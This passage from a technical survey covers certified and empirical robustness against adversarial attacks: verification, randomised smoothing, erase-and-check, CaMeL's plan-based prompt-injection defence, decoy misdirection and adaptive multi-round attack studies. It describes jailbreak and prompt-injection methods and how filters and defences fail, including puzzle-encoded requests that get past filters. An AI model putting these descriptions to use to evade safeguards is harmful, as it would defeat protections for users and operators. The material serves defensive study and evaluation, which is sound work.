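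Their algorithm avoids most of these combinations. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU rule, then repairs the ReLUs that violate it. It splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same ReLU keep failing. The result is either an input that breaks the required property or a proof that no such input exists. Katz and colleagues applied the algorithm to 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

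They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by building networks that encode logic puzzles. Take a puzzle with many clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

needs only one ReLU, and equals 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up this expression over *n* clauses can output *n* only if some choice of inputs satisfies them all. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

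NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. Still, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that verifying a single instance can take several days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a set of problems from six image networks that researchers had trained specifically to be certifiable. A leading verifier with a large computing budget left some of these problems unsolved. The report calls exact verification a major bottleneck, since better training has little practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantee. These are small convolutional networks for small images, so exact verification of a large language model is far from feasible.

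### Looser bounds that take less time

A verifier can save time by calculating a range that contains every possible output, even if the range is too wide. The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and the attacker can choose any *x* between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so the interval method gives a range from 0 to 2 for the sum. But the two ReLUs are never both positive, so the sum never exceeds 1. If an attack needs an output above 1.5 to succeed, the network is safe, but the interval method can't certify it.

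Splitting the problem tightens the bound. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU always outputs 0, so the range is 0 to 1. The same holds for the first ReLU when *x* is between −1 and 0, so both halves are certified. The verifier in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* combines splitting with linear bounds instead of plain intervals. It gives an exact answer if it can split enough times, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

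Another approach is to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly as the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains how such networks provide a guarantee from a single run. Suppose the gap between the two highest scores changes by at most 2 for every unit that the input moves. If the gap is 0.8, no input change smaller than 0.4 can close it, so the label is safe within that distance. The limit on the rate of change has to be part of the design, because estimates of that limit for ordinary networks tend to be much too high, which makes the guaranteed distance too small to be useful.

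### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with large networks because it needs no analysis of their internal structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for it. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and answers with the most common label. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of that label, and suppose it exceeds one half. Then no attacker can change the answer by moving the input less than

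$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where distance means straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 90 per cent, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would allow an attacker to change one value completely or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

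The proof identifies the most vulnerable of all classifiers that label 90 per cent of the noisy copies correctly. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson criterion shows that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack, 1.28 standard deviations from the original input. Moving the input by 0.5 shifts the noisy copies one standard deviation towards this boundary, which lowers the share of correct labels to 61 per cent. At a distance of 0.64 the share reaches 50 per cent, and beyond that the majority label can change.

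We cannot certify a larger radius from $p_A$ alone, because the worst-case classifier is consistent with the same $p_A$. A real network may still withstand larger changes, since its decision boundary is rarely flat and perpendicular to the attack.

The defender cannot compute $p_A$ exactly and has to estimate it from noisy copies of the input, so the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error per certificate. At that level, 66 copies that all receive the same label are enough to show that $p_A$ is at least 90 per cent. Certifying a large radius takes far more copies. Even if they all receive the same label, 10,000 copies can certify at most 3.2σ and 100,000 at most 3.8σ. In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

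Prediction takes less computation because a small sample often shows a clear majority. If there is no clear majority, the system declines to answer. An attacker can make it decline often by moving an image to a point where two labels are almost tied. The certificate rules out only wrong labels within the radius, so a defender who counts a declined answer as a successful attack needs a stronger certificate.

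More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 per cent. A loss limit therefore restricts σ and the size of the attacks the defender can rule out. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues that no single noise level works well at both small and large radii, and uses different levels for different inputs. For each certificate, its ImageNet system passes 10,000 noisy copies of the image through a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier.

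The certified radius also has to cover every change the attacker is allowed to make. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the attacker may change each of them by up to 8 steps out of 255, as in the experiments above, the altered image can be a straight-line distance of 1.74 from the original. A radius of 0.64 covers all such attacks only up to 2.9 steps per value. To cover 8 steps with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to label at least 99.97 per cent of the noisy copies correctly.

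### How much accuracy can researchers certify?

The best certified accuracies are still well below ordinary accuracy on anything harder than handwritten digits. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares networks with built-in rate limits on CIFAR-10. The highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (0.42) is 49.0 per cent, from an earlier network called AOL. AOL labels 71.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, while the ordinary wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 95.2 per cent. The designs differ, but even a defender who allowed a loss of 20 points on unaltered images could not replace the ordinary network with AOL.

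On the MNIST handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certifies 92.0 per cent of images at a radius of 1.25. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines smoothing with rate-limited layers and reports results at a radius of 2.0, where certification is much harder.

| Source | Images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
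|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | MNIST | 1.25 | 92.0 |
| AOL, in *LipNeXt* | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 49.0 |
| *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* | CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* | ImageNet | 2.0 | 24.8 |

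ImageNet images have many more colour values, so the same total distance allows a smaller change to each, and a large image stays recognisable under more noise. The higher figure for ImageNet therefore does not mean that its images are easier to classify.

Accuracy under attack is usually much higher than certified accuracy, but the difference is hard to interpret. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* attributes its gap to pessimistic bounds, but its certificates limit straight-line distance while its attacks limit the change to each colour value. The two numbers describe different attacker classes, so the true worst case for either class need not lie between them. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which studied networks that label every pixel of a photograph, found that the gap grew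 with the size of the allowed change. Its explanation is that the certificates are tight only for small changes and that the attacks may have missed the worst case.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses smoothing to certify language models that classify network traffic, a mostly numerical input, as normal or hostile. Accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by 16 to 32 points. The attacks were transferred from other models, so part of this gap probably exists because the attacks were weak, not because the certificate was loose.

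The same paper shows how much certified accuracy depends on the choice of radius. Its standard figure for Llama-3-8B on one dataset is 81.7 per cent, at a Euclidean radius of 0.05. But its threat model lets the attacker change each feature by up to 0.05. Covering all such changes requires a radius of 0.25, which lowers certified accuracy to 65.0 per cent. On a second dataset, the figure falls from 76.2 to 69.4 per cent.

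### Erasing words from a prompt

Text has no natural equivalent of a small distance, but a certificate can assume a limit on how many tokens an attacker adds. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced such a method, erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The system erases up to *d* tokens from the prompt, trying every position where the assumed class of attacker could have added them. It runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

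Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt *P*, and an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to hide it. One of the erasures removes exactly those tokens and restores *P*, which the filter flags. No choice of added tokens can prevent this, even if the attacker knows the whole system. So if the filter catches 95 per cent of a set of harmful prompts in their plain form, the worst-case success rate of this attack on that set is at most 5 per cent.

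The cost depends on where the attacker may write. For a prompt of 100 tokens:

- If the attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end, the filter runs 21 times.
- If the attacker inserts one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, it runs 1,811 times.
- If the attacker scatters just 3 tokens anywhere, it runs 166,751 times.

More checks also produce more false alarms, because a single flag is enough to reject the prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless texts, 21 checks can raise the rate to 2.1 per cent, which exceeds a 2-point loss limit. The increase is smaller when the filter makes the same mistakes on overlapping texts. The paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as *d* grows, especially when Llama 2 serves as the filter, and gives running time as the method's main limitation.

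Erase-and-check covers the gradient attack mentioned earlier, which adds a string of 20 tokens to a harmful request. If an attacker rewords the request instead, the certificate no longer applies, because erasing tokens cannot restore the original. The automated searches and human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study could rewrite whole prompts, so the certificate does not bound their success rate.

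### Guarantees from the design of an agent

A defender can prove some guarantees against prompt injection without predicting how the model reacts to text, by keeping untrusted text away from the decision about which actions to take. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this by having the agent turn the user's request into a plan before it reads any emails, web pages or other outside data. The plan is a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.

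Let *r* be the user's request and *u* the untrusted text. If the list of possible tool calls depends only on *r*, it is the same for every *u*. An attacker who controls only *u* therefore cannot trigger a tool call outside the list, however many attempts they make and however well they know the defence. The supremum of the attacker's success rate for that goal is zero. This is a much stronger result than a low success rate in a test, but it holds only if the software prevents *u* from affecting the list and the user hasn't pasted untrusted text into the request.

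The attacker may still influence the values that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address given in a document. A line injected into the document cannot add a file deletion to the plan, but it may supply a different address. CaMeL therefore also tracks where data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes these capability checks, which allow or block a tool call according to the origin of its data and the context. A rule against sending private files to addresses from untrusted documents stops this attack, but it also blocks the user's legitimate request unless the system asks the user to confirm the address.

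The main practical objection is benign loss, which exceeded 30 points for CaMeL in the *Kairos* comparison. Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan at all. If a user says "do whatever the client's email asks", the choice of tools depends on the email, so a system that fully enforces the separation has to refuse the request or ask the user to approve each step.

The guarantee also does not cover several kinds of harm. Untrusted text can make a summary false without any forbidden tool call. Jailbreaks are not covered either, because the attacker writes the trusted request. The implementation can also weaken the proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the plans use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types, error handling and ability to inspect its own code make it hard to establish strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, if untrusted data can trigger an error,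 it may change which line of the plan runs next.

### When the worst attacker can be calculated

The inner problem has an exact solution in some models of network security, because the attacker has a finite number of policies. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) represents a system as a graph of security controls between an entry point and a target. Each attempt on a control takes time and succeeds with a known probability. That probability never rises after a failure, and too many failures lock the attacker out of it. The attacker sees every result and may switch to another route at any time.

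The defender decides how much time an attempt on each control takes, by adding delays. Honest users face the same delays, so the total is fixed at 1. The problem is

$$\min_{\ell \ge 0,\; \sum_e \ell_e = 1} \; \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda T}\big],$$

where $\ell_e$ is the time for one attempt on control *e*, π is the attacker's policy, *T* is the total time until the attacker reaches the target (infinite if they never do), and λ is a constant. This value is not directly an ASR. But if the defender detects the attacker at a constant rate λ during the attack, and detection ends it, the value equals the probability that the attacker reaches the target undetected.

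Suppose λ = 1 and the defender divides a total delay of 1 between two controls, each of which takes one attempt to defeat. If the attacker needs to defeat only one control, they choose the faster one, so the defender does best by giving each a delay of 0.5, which yields a value of 0.61. If the attacker has to defeat both in turn, they face the full delay of 1 however the defender divides it, and the value is 0.37.

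The attacker's problem is harder because one success can open several new routes. Tan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1 and fixed delays. An attack on one control takes 2.5 units of time and is certain to succeed, which gives a value of 0.082. An attack on another is certain to succeed after 1 unit and opens 20 further controls, each of which the attacker can try once, taking 0.1 units with a 10 per cent chance of success. An attacker who evaluates the 20 routes separately overlooks their shared first step and chooses the slow control. The best attacker breaks the faster control first and achieves 0.177. A defender who tested only against the attacker who chose the slow control would underestimate the worst case by more than half.

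Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker's best policy is to always try the available control with the highest index. A control's index measures how good the attacker's other options would have to be before they gave up on it. Their algorithm calculates all the indices in polynomial time, and took less than 15 seconds on every network in a speed test where a standard exact solver ran out of time after 15 minutes. The worst-case value is also a convex function of the delays, so the defender can find the best allocation by following its slope without getting stuck at a local minimum. Finding the attacker's best policy becomes NP-hard if the graph sometimes requires the attacker to complete several parallel branches instead of just one.

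Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, solve a simpler kind of game with no chance events, where the only question is whether the attacker can ever force an unsafe state. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state as lost.
2. If it is the attacker's turn and at least one allowed move leads to a lost state, mark the current state as lost.
3. If it is the defender's turn and every move leads to a lost state, mark the current state as lost.
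4. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the starting state isn't lost, the defender has a strategy that holds against every attacker in the class; otherwise, no defence can work. This settles both the inner and the outer problem, whereas a failed search for a defence could never establish that none can work.

The safety requirement still has to include everything the defender cares about. Hsain and Almuhammadi certified two network layouts with nearly identical structural profiles. When they trained attackers and defenders within the rules of each game, the defender kept an average of 22.7 per cent of the computers clean in one layout and 80.7 per cent in the other. Both networks met the formal requirement, but an organisation that limits lost service might accept only the second.

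Neither method can list everything a language model might read or write. A defender can sometimes avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker controls the model completely, then checking which tool calls the model's permissions allow. The number of relevant states may then be small enough to compute an exact answer. The resulting bound is pessimistic because the calculation ignores the model's own resistance to attacks.

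### A bound that rests on measured error rates

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) derives a different kind of upper bound for automated jailbreaks. The attacker uses a judge model to pick out promising responses, then checks at most *K* of them by hand. If the defence blocks what it detects, the judge can easily recognise the refusals. Suppose the defence misses 1 per cent of harmful responses and the judge recognises 90 per cent of those. Each attempt then has a 0.9 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 60 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 500.

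The proposed defence replaces refusals with harmless answers that look like successes. The attacker's short list then fills up with decoys. As the number of attempts grows without limit, the ASR stays at or below

$$1 - \left(\frac{f}{s+f}\right)^{K}, \qquad s = (1-\beta_A)\,\beta_D, \qquad f = (1-\beta_D)\,\gamma_A .$$

- $\beta_D$ is the share of harmful responses that the defence misses.
- $\beta_A$ is the share of harmful responses that the attacker's judge wrongly rejects.
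- $\gamma_A$ is the share of decoys that the judge accepts.
- $s$ is the chance that an attempt puts a real success on the short list, and $f$ is the chance that it puts a decoy there. Both assume prompts that would always work on the undefended model.

In one test with a panel of six judges, $\gamma_A$ was 42 per cent and $\beta_A$ was 10 per cent. If the defence again misses 1 per cent of harmful responses, the bound is 2.1 per cent for an attacker who checks one candidate and 10.2 per cent for one who checks five. By the same formula it reaches 88 per cent for 100 checks, so the protection depends on attackers being unable to check many candidates. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude attackers who can easily verify every attempt. That leaves out many prompt injections, because someone trying to steal a file, for example, knows the attack worked when the file arrives.

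The limit holds even if attempts are not independent, provided that the chance of finding another promising candidate never shrinks towards zero. It also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, that the defence and the judge make their mistakes independently for a given type of response, and that the hand checks succeed independently. Fixed error rates are a serious restriction in a worst-case analysis, because an attacker who finds a wording that the defence always misses raises $\beta_D$ to 1 and the bound to 100 per cent. The formula's limit on success therefore depends on assumptions about the attacker's tools, whereas erase-and-check covers every possible string within its length limit.

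Small experiments support the mechanism. When Soosahabi and Namsani told the judge in the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR to expect decoys, PAIR succeeded on 2 of 50 goals against misdirection and 5 of 50 against blocking. They did not study the effect on honest users. Under misdirection, a false alarm produces not a refusal but a misleading answer, which may be worse for the user and would not appear in a count of refusals.

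### What filters cannot guarantee

Computational limits are a separate obstacle to a general certificate for filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are significant computational barriers to filtering both the prompts and the responses of language models. These assumptions, which everyday encryption relies on, state that certain problems take too much computing to solve. The paper concludes that a developer cannot make a model safe by leaving its abilities intact and relying on separate filters to judge harm.

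A simplified example shows how such a barrier can arise. Suppose a filter has one second to process each prompt and the model has a minute. An attacker encodes a harmful request in a puzzle that takes 30 seconds to solve. The model can recover the request, but the filter cannot distinguish this puzzle from any other. Rejecting all puzzles would also reject those of honest users. The loss limit makes the problem hard, since without it the filter could block everything and would need no computation.

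The result shows that hard cases exist for filters in general, but it doesn't give a success rate for attacks on a particular filter. It also doesn't rule out certificates for a restricted class of attacks, such as those that add a few tokens, and it doesn't apply to limits on what an agent may do after reading the prompt.

For a jailbreak attacker who can write any prompt, none of these methods gives a useful bound on a general-purpose language model. For an agent that reads untrusted text, a defender can usefully bound the attacker's success at some goals but not others. Suppose the attacker might trigger an unplanned tool call, change a value in a planned one, or falsify a summary. The worst-case probability of at least one of these harms is no more than the sum of their three bounds. A fixed plan makes the first bound zero, but without a certificate for the other two, the combined bound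 is still 100 per cent. The partial guarantee is still useful if unplanned actions would cause most of the damage, as they might for an agent that can transfer money but only needs to read invoices.

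## What do experiments measure in place of the worst case, and why?

Without a useful upper bound for jailbreaks, researchers measure how well particular attacks work. Each measurement is an attack-strength term,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(d, a, b),$$

the success rate of a named attack *a* against a defence *d* when the attacker may spend effort *b*. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, for example, *d* is Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, *a* is the evolutionary search, *b* is up to 800 queries per scenario, and the ASR is 99 per cent.

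The highest rate among the tested attacks is still only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Why researchers settle for a lower bound

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move from image classifiers to language models made adversarial machine learning problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and any prompt might produce one. Some prompts that produce harmful text are not worth counting as attacks. For example, a user who types a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

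Automated search is also weaker against language models. Automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people, but Rando and colleagues cite evidence that people still found stronger attacks on language models, using invented personas, long conversations and social engineering. Later results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that this gap may have narrowed. Even so, no program can check every idea a person might have, because nobody can list them all.

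Judging whether an attack succeeded adds further errors. A judge model may count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and an attack that works on the guarded model may also work on the judge. If a developer built the judge into the defence and rejected every answer it classified as harmful, the defence would get a perfect score in any test that used the same judge.

Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences for language models on principled foundations. Their pessimism fits jailbreaks better than agents, because a fixed plan can rule out some of an agent's actions altogether. Rando and colleagues also report an opposing view that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler to defend against than altered images, since the system only has to prevent a behaviour, whatever the context. The limit on benign loss removes much of that simplicity, because the system still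 has to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Operators would need measures of attack strength even if they knew the supremum of the attack success rate. If it were 100 per cent, they would still want to know whether a successful attack takes a few seconds or a year of skilled work. In Robey's 2024 thesis, which used a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three US cents to find a successful jailbreak.

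### Averages and quantiles

Researchers can also replace the supremum with a quantity that is easier to estimate, such as the average over attackers, which Pfister and colleagues used. The equivalent for images is the average loss over random changes, but Robey notes that training on these has not produced classifiers that resist difficult changes.

Two other families of measures lie between the average and the maximum. One raises the losses to a power *q*, averages them and takes the *q*-th root. The other computes

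$$\frac{1}{t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\,\ell}\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss. Both approach the maximum as *q* or *t* grows (ignoring changes that have zero probability), but neither parameter tells a developer which attacks the measure leaves out.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, the paper behind another chapter of the thesis, propose the ρ-essential supremum:

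$$\rho\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}_{\delta \sim r}\; \ell(\delta) = \inf \big\{ u : P_{\delta \sim r}[\,\ell(\delta) > u\,] \le \rho \big\}.$$

One substitute for the worst-case loss is the lowest level that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of the changes δ drawn from a distribution *r*. With ρ = 0.01, it ignores the worst 1 per cent of changes. It never exceeds the worst-case loss, and raising ρ never increases it. If the loss only records whether the classifier is right or wrong, an image counts as a failure only when more than a share ρ of the changes fool it.

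The same definition applies to attackers. Suppose that 98 per cent of the attackers facing the same invented filter and hardened model are static, 1 per cent are query-based and 1 per cent are fully informed.

| Measure of attack success (%) | Filter | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Ignoring the worst 2 per cent of attackers | 2 | 5 |
| Ignoring the worst 1 per cent of attackers | 70 | 30 |
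| Supremum | 90 | 60 |

The filter is better when the share of skilled attackers, ρ, is 2 per cent and much worse when it is 1 per cent. A defender who can't estimate ρ to within a percentage point therefore can't rely on this measure to choose between the filter and the alternative.

Robey and colleagues argue that much of the drop in ordinary accuracy from robust training comes from guarding against a few rare changes to the input. For a simple classification problem, they prove that this drop vanishes as the number of dimensions grows if the classifier may fail on a small share of changes, but not if it must resist every change. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every baseline by six points when models had to resist 99 per cent of the allowed changes.

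The geometry behind that theorem also shows why the measure is a poor guide to security. Suppose an attacker can move an image with 3,072 colour values by up to 1 unit in any direction. If we draw changes uniformly from this set, 99 per cent of them move the image less than 0.042 units towards any given flat boundary. A classifier with its boundary 0.05 units away therefore passes the test at ρ = 1 per cent, but an attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary can cross it with a twentieth of the permitted movement. The quantile suits random noise and other accidents, but not an attacker who searches for the rare changes it leaves out.

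An image still passes the test at ρ = 1 per cent when 1 per cent of the changes to it cause an error, so even an attacker who guesses at random can succeed by trying repeatedly.

### Success as a function of effort

One way to account for repeated attempts is to plot the share of targets broken against the attacker's effort. In the following invented example, a single attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time in every row.

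| Targets | ASR after 1 attempt (%) | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt on any target has a 1 per cent chance | 1 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| Half the targets have a 2 per cent chance per attempt, the rest none | 1 | 9.1 | 43.4 | 50.0 |
| 1 per cent of targets always fall, the rest never do | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test with one attempt per target cannot distinguish these cases, although they call for different responses. In the first case, an operator gains a lot by limiting attempts or closing accounts after repeated failed attempts. In the last, such limits achieve nothing, and the developer needs to find and fix the few targets on which attacks always succeed.

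The first row is also an upper limit for an attacker who makes independent attempts that never get stronger. The chance of at least one success in *b* attempts, $1-(1-p)^b$, is concave in *p*, so differences in *p* between targets can only lower the average. If a measured curve rises above this limit by more than chance would explain, the attacker is probably learning from failures or at least avoiding attempts that have already failed.

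### Fifteen rounds of adaptation

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured such a curve in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using language models as both attackers and defenders. In each of 21 scenarios, the defender has a job and the attacker controls part of the defender's input. In one, the defender is a coding assistant whose context includes a previous user's password. In another, the defender decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. A program checks the defender's output for a forbidden result, such as the password or an acceptance. The defenders had no working tools, so the tests measured what they wrote rather than real actions.

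The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's responses and feedback from the check. The defender started each round afresh. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in every combination, for 945 battles in all.

| Rounds allowed | ASR, Opus defending (%) | GPT-5.4 defending (%) | Gemini defending (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
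| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 has a lower attack success rate than Opus after ten rounds and a higher one after fifteen. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how a ranking can depend on how many rounds the researchers run. The curve was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation.

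The results for shorter budgets come from the same 15-round battles, cut off early. An attacker who knew it had only one attempt might have opened with something stronger, so the first row may understate what a single attempt can achieve.

If every attempt had been as strong as the first, 15 independent rounds would have produced an ASR of at most 4.7 per cent. The measured ASR was 11.4 per cent, which suggests that the attackers learned, though three first-round successes are too few to establish this. A control experiment in three of the scenarios gives better evidence. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles when it had access to its history and none of 36 when it did not, with 15 attempts per battle in both cases.

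The attacker's success also depends on the defender's memory. In another experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that the attacker won 57 per cent of battles against a defender that started afresh each round, but 31 per cent when the defender remembered the conversation. When they also gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation, it won 15 per cent. Fifteen attempts in new sessions are therefore not equivalent to fifteen messages in one conversation. An attacker who can freely open new sessions will choose whichever works better.

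The overall rates also average over goals, which can hide a serious weakness. In a larger follow-up, attackers obtained the password from Opus in 30 of 60 battles, from GPT-5.4 in 6 and from Gemini in 3. In the conference scenario, they won 26 of 60 battles against Gemini, 1 against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus. Opus's overall rate of 7.9 per cent therefore greatly understates the risk from an attacker who wants a password.

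The definition of success can change the results as much as the number of rounds. The main check mostly covers particular fields of the output. Scanning the whole output for protected information raises the total from 108 successes to 152 and puts Opus at 15.2 per cent, above GPT-5.4 at 10.8. Some of the added cases only repeat information that the attacker had supplied, but the main check also misses some real leaks inside refusals. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives 15-round rates of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, compared with 7.9 to 16.8 in the revised paper.

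### How much depends on the attacker

The same battles show how much ASR depends on the attacking model. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini won 38, and GPT-5.4 won 17. A developer who tested only with GPT-5.4 would have measured about a third of Opus's success rate against the same defenders. A model may attack poorly because it refuses to write attacks, and Jain and colleagues note that people can try strategies that models decline.

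The software around the model also affects the attack success rate (ASR). In an open competition, every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, but wrote its own program to direct it. Average ASR varied by 26.5 points across the defending programs and by 23.3 across the attacking ones. A published ASR can therefore reflect the tester's skill almost as much as the strength of the defence.

Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. This count is a poor measure of variety because it treats two inputs as the same only if they match exactly, and the combined counts of 25, 30 and 53 equal the total numbers of wins against each defender. The three attackers also fought three times as many battles as the best one alone. Against Opus, the best attacker won 15 of 105 battles. At that rate it would have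 won about 45 of 315, compared with the combined group's 25.

Counting the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is more informative. Adding the other two attackers to Opus left that count at 7 against Opus, and raised it from 8 to 9 against GPT-5.4 and from 9 to 12 against Gemini. Even this may overstate the benefit of adding attackers. One of the three scenarios added against Gemini involved a game merchant, and Opus had lost all five of its battles there as attacker. In a later experiment on the same scenario, Opus won 10 of 15 against Gemini. Either the first result was unlucky or something changed between the experiments, but more attempts with Opus alone might have produced some of the gain that seemed to require other attackers.

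### Static and adaptive attacks

A successful adaptive attack becomes a static one when someone saves and replays it. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences, which worked 67 per cent of the time against the original defender and 12 per cent of the time against the other two. An attack that succeeds once may therefore fail when replayed against the same model. The low rate against other models helps explain why a collection of old attacks is a weak test of a new system, although transfer varied greatly. Sequences that had worked against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini, while those that had worked against Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4.

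*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on four types of defence. For each defence, it takes the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones. Averaged across defences, these rates were 21.7 per cent for static attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

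He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. That choice may explain some of the gap between the static and adaptive results. It is fairer to compare each defence with the undefended model under the same kind of attack, as the next table does for Qwen3-4B. Its figures are averages over five static attacks and six adaptive searches. RETA, the paper's own defence, trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request.

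| Defence | Type | Average static ASR (%) | Average adaptive ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 29.1 | 28.3 |
| Sandwiching | Prompt | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 10.3 | 27.9 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 3.3 | 33.8 |
| DataSentinel | Hidden information | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| MELON | Hidden information | 3.9 | 20.8 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 3.5 | 12.5 |
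| RETA | Training | 2.9 | 2.9 |

PIGuard stopped about nine in ten of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but on average it did not reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The prompt-based defences protected almost as well against adaptive attacks as against static ones, though Spotlighting gave little protection against either. Results on Llama-3.1-8B show a similar pattern. With PIGuard, 2.5 per cent of static attacks and 18.8 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 13.5 and 14.2 per cent for the undefended model. A reader therefore cannot estimate an adaptive result by adding a fixed number of points to a static one, because the difference can be close to zero or large enough to cancel the defence's whole benefit.

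Averaging over attacks also hides the strongest one. RETA's adaptive average is 2.9 per cent, but the genetic search alone reached 7.5 per cent. RETA uses the same kind of strategy dictionary as *PIPETTE*, and the two papers share some measurements, so their results are not independent evidence.

He and colleagues also report that successful attacks on Qwen3-4B took a median of 19 iterations against RETA and 11 against Meta-SecAlign. RETA's average ASR corresponds to only seven successes in 240 searches, six for each of 40 cases, so its median leaves out the 233 searches that failed. An iteration also means something different for each attack. A curve for each attack showing the share of all 40 cases broken within a given number of queries would include the failures and allow a fairer comparison.

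### When feedback adds little

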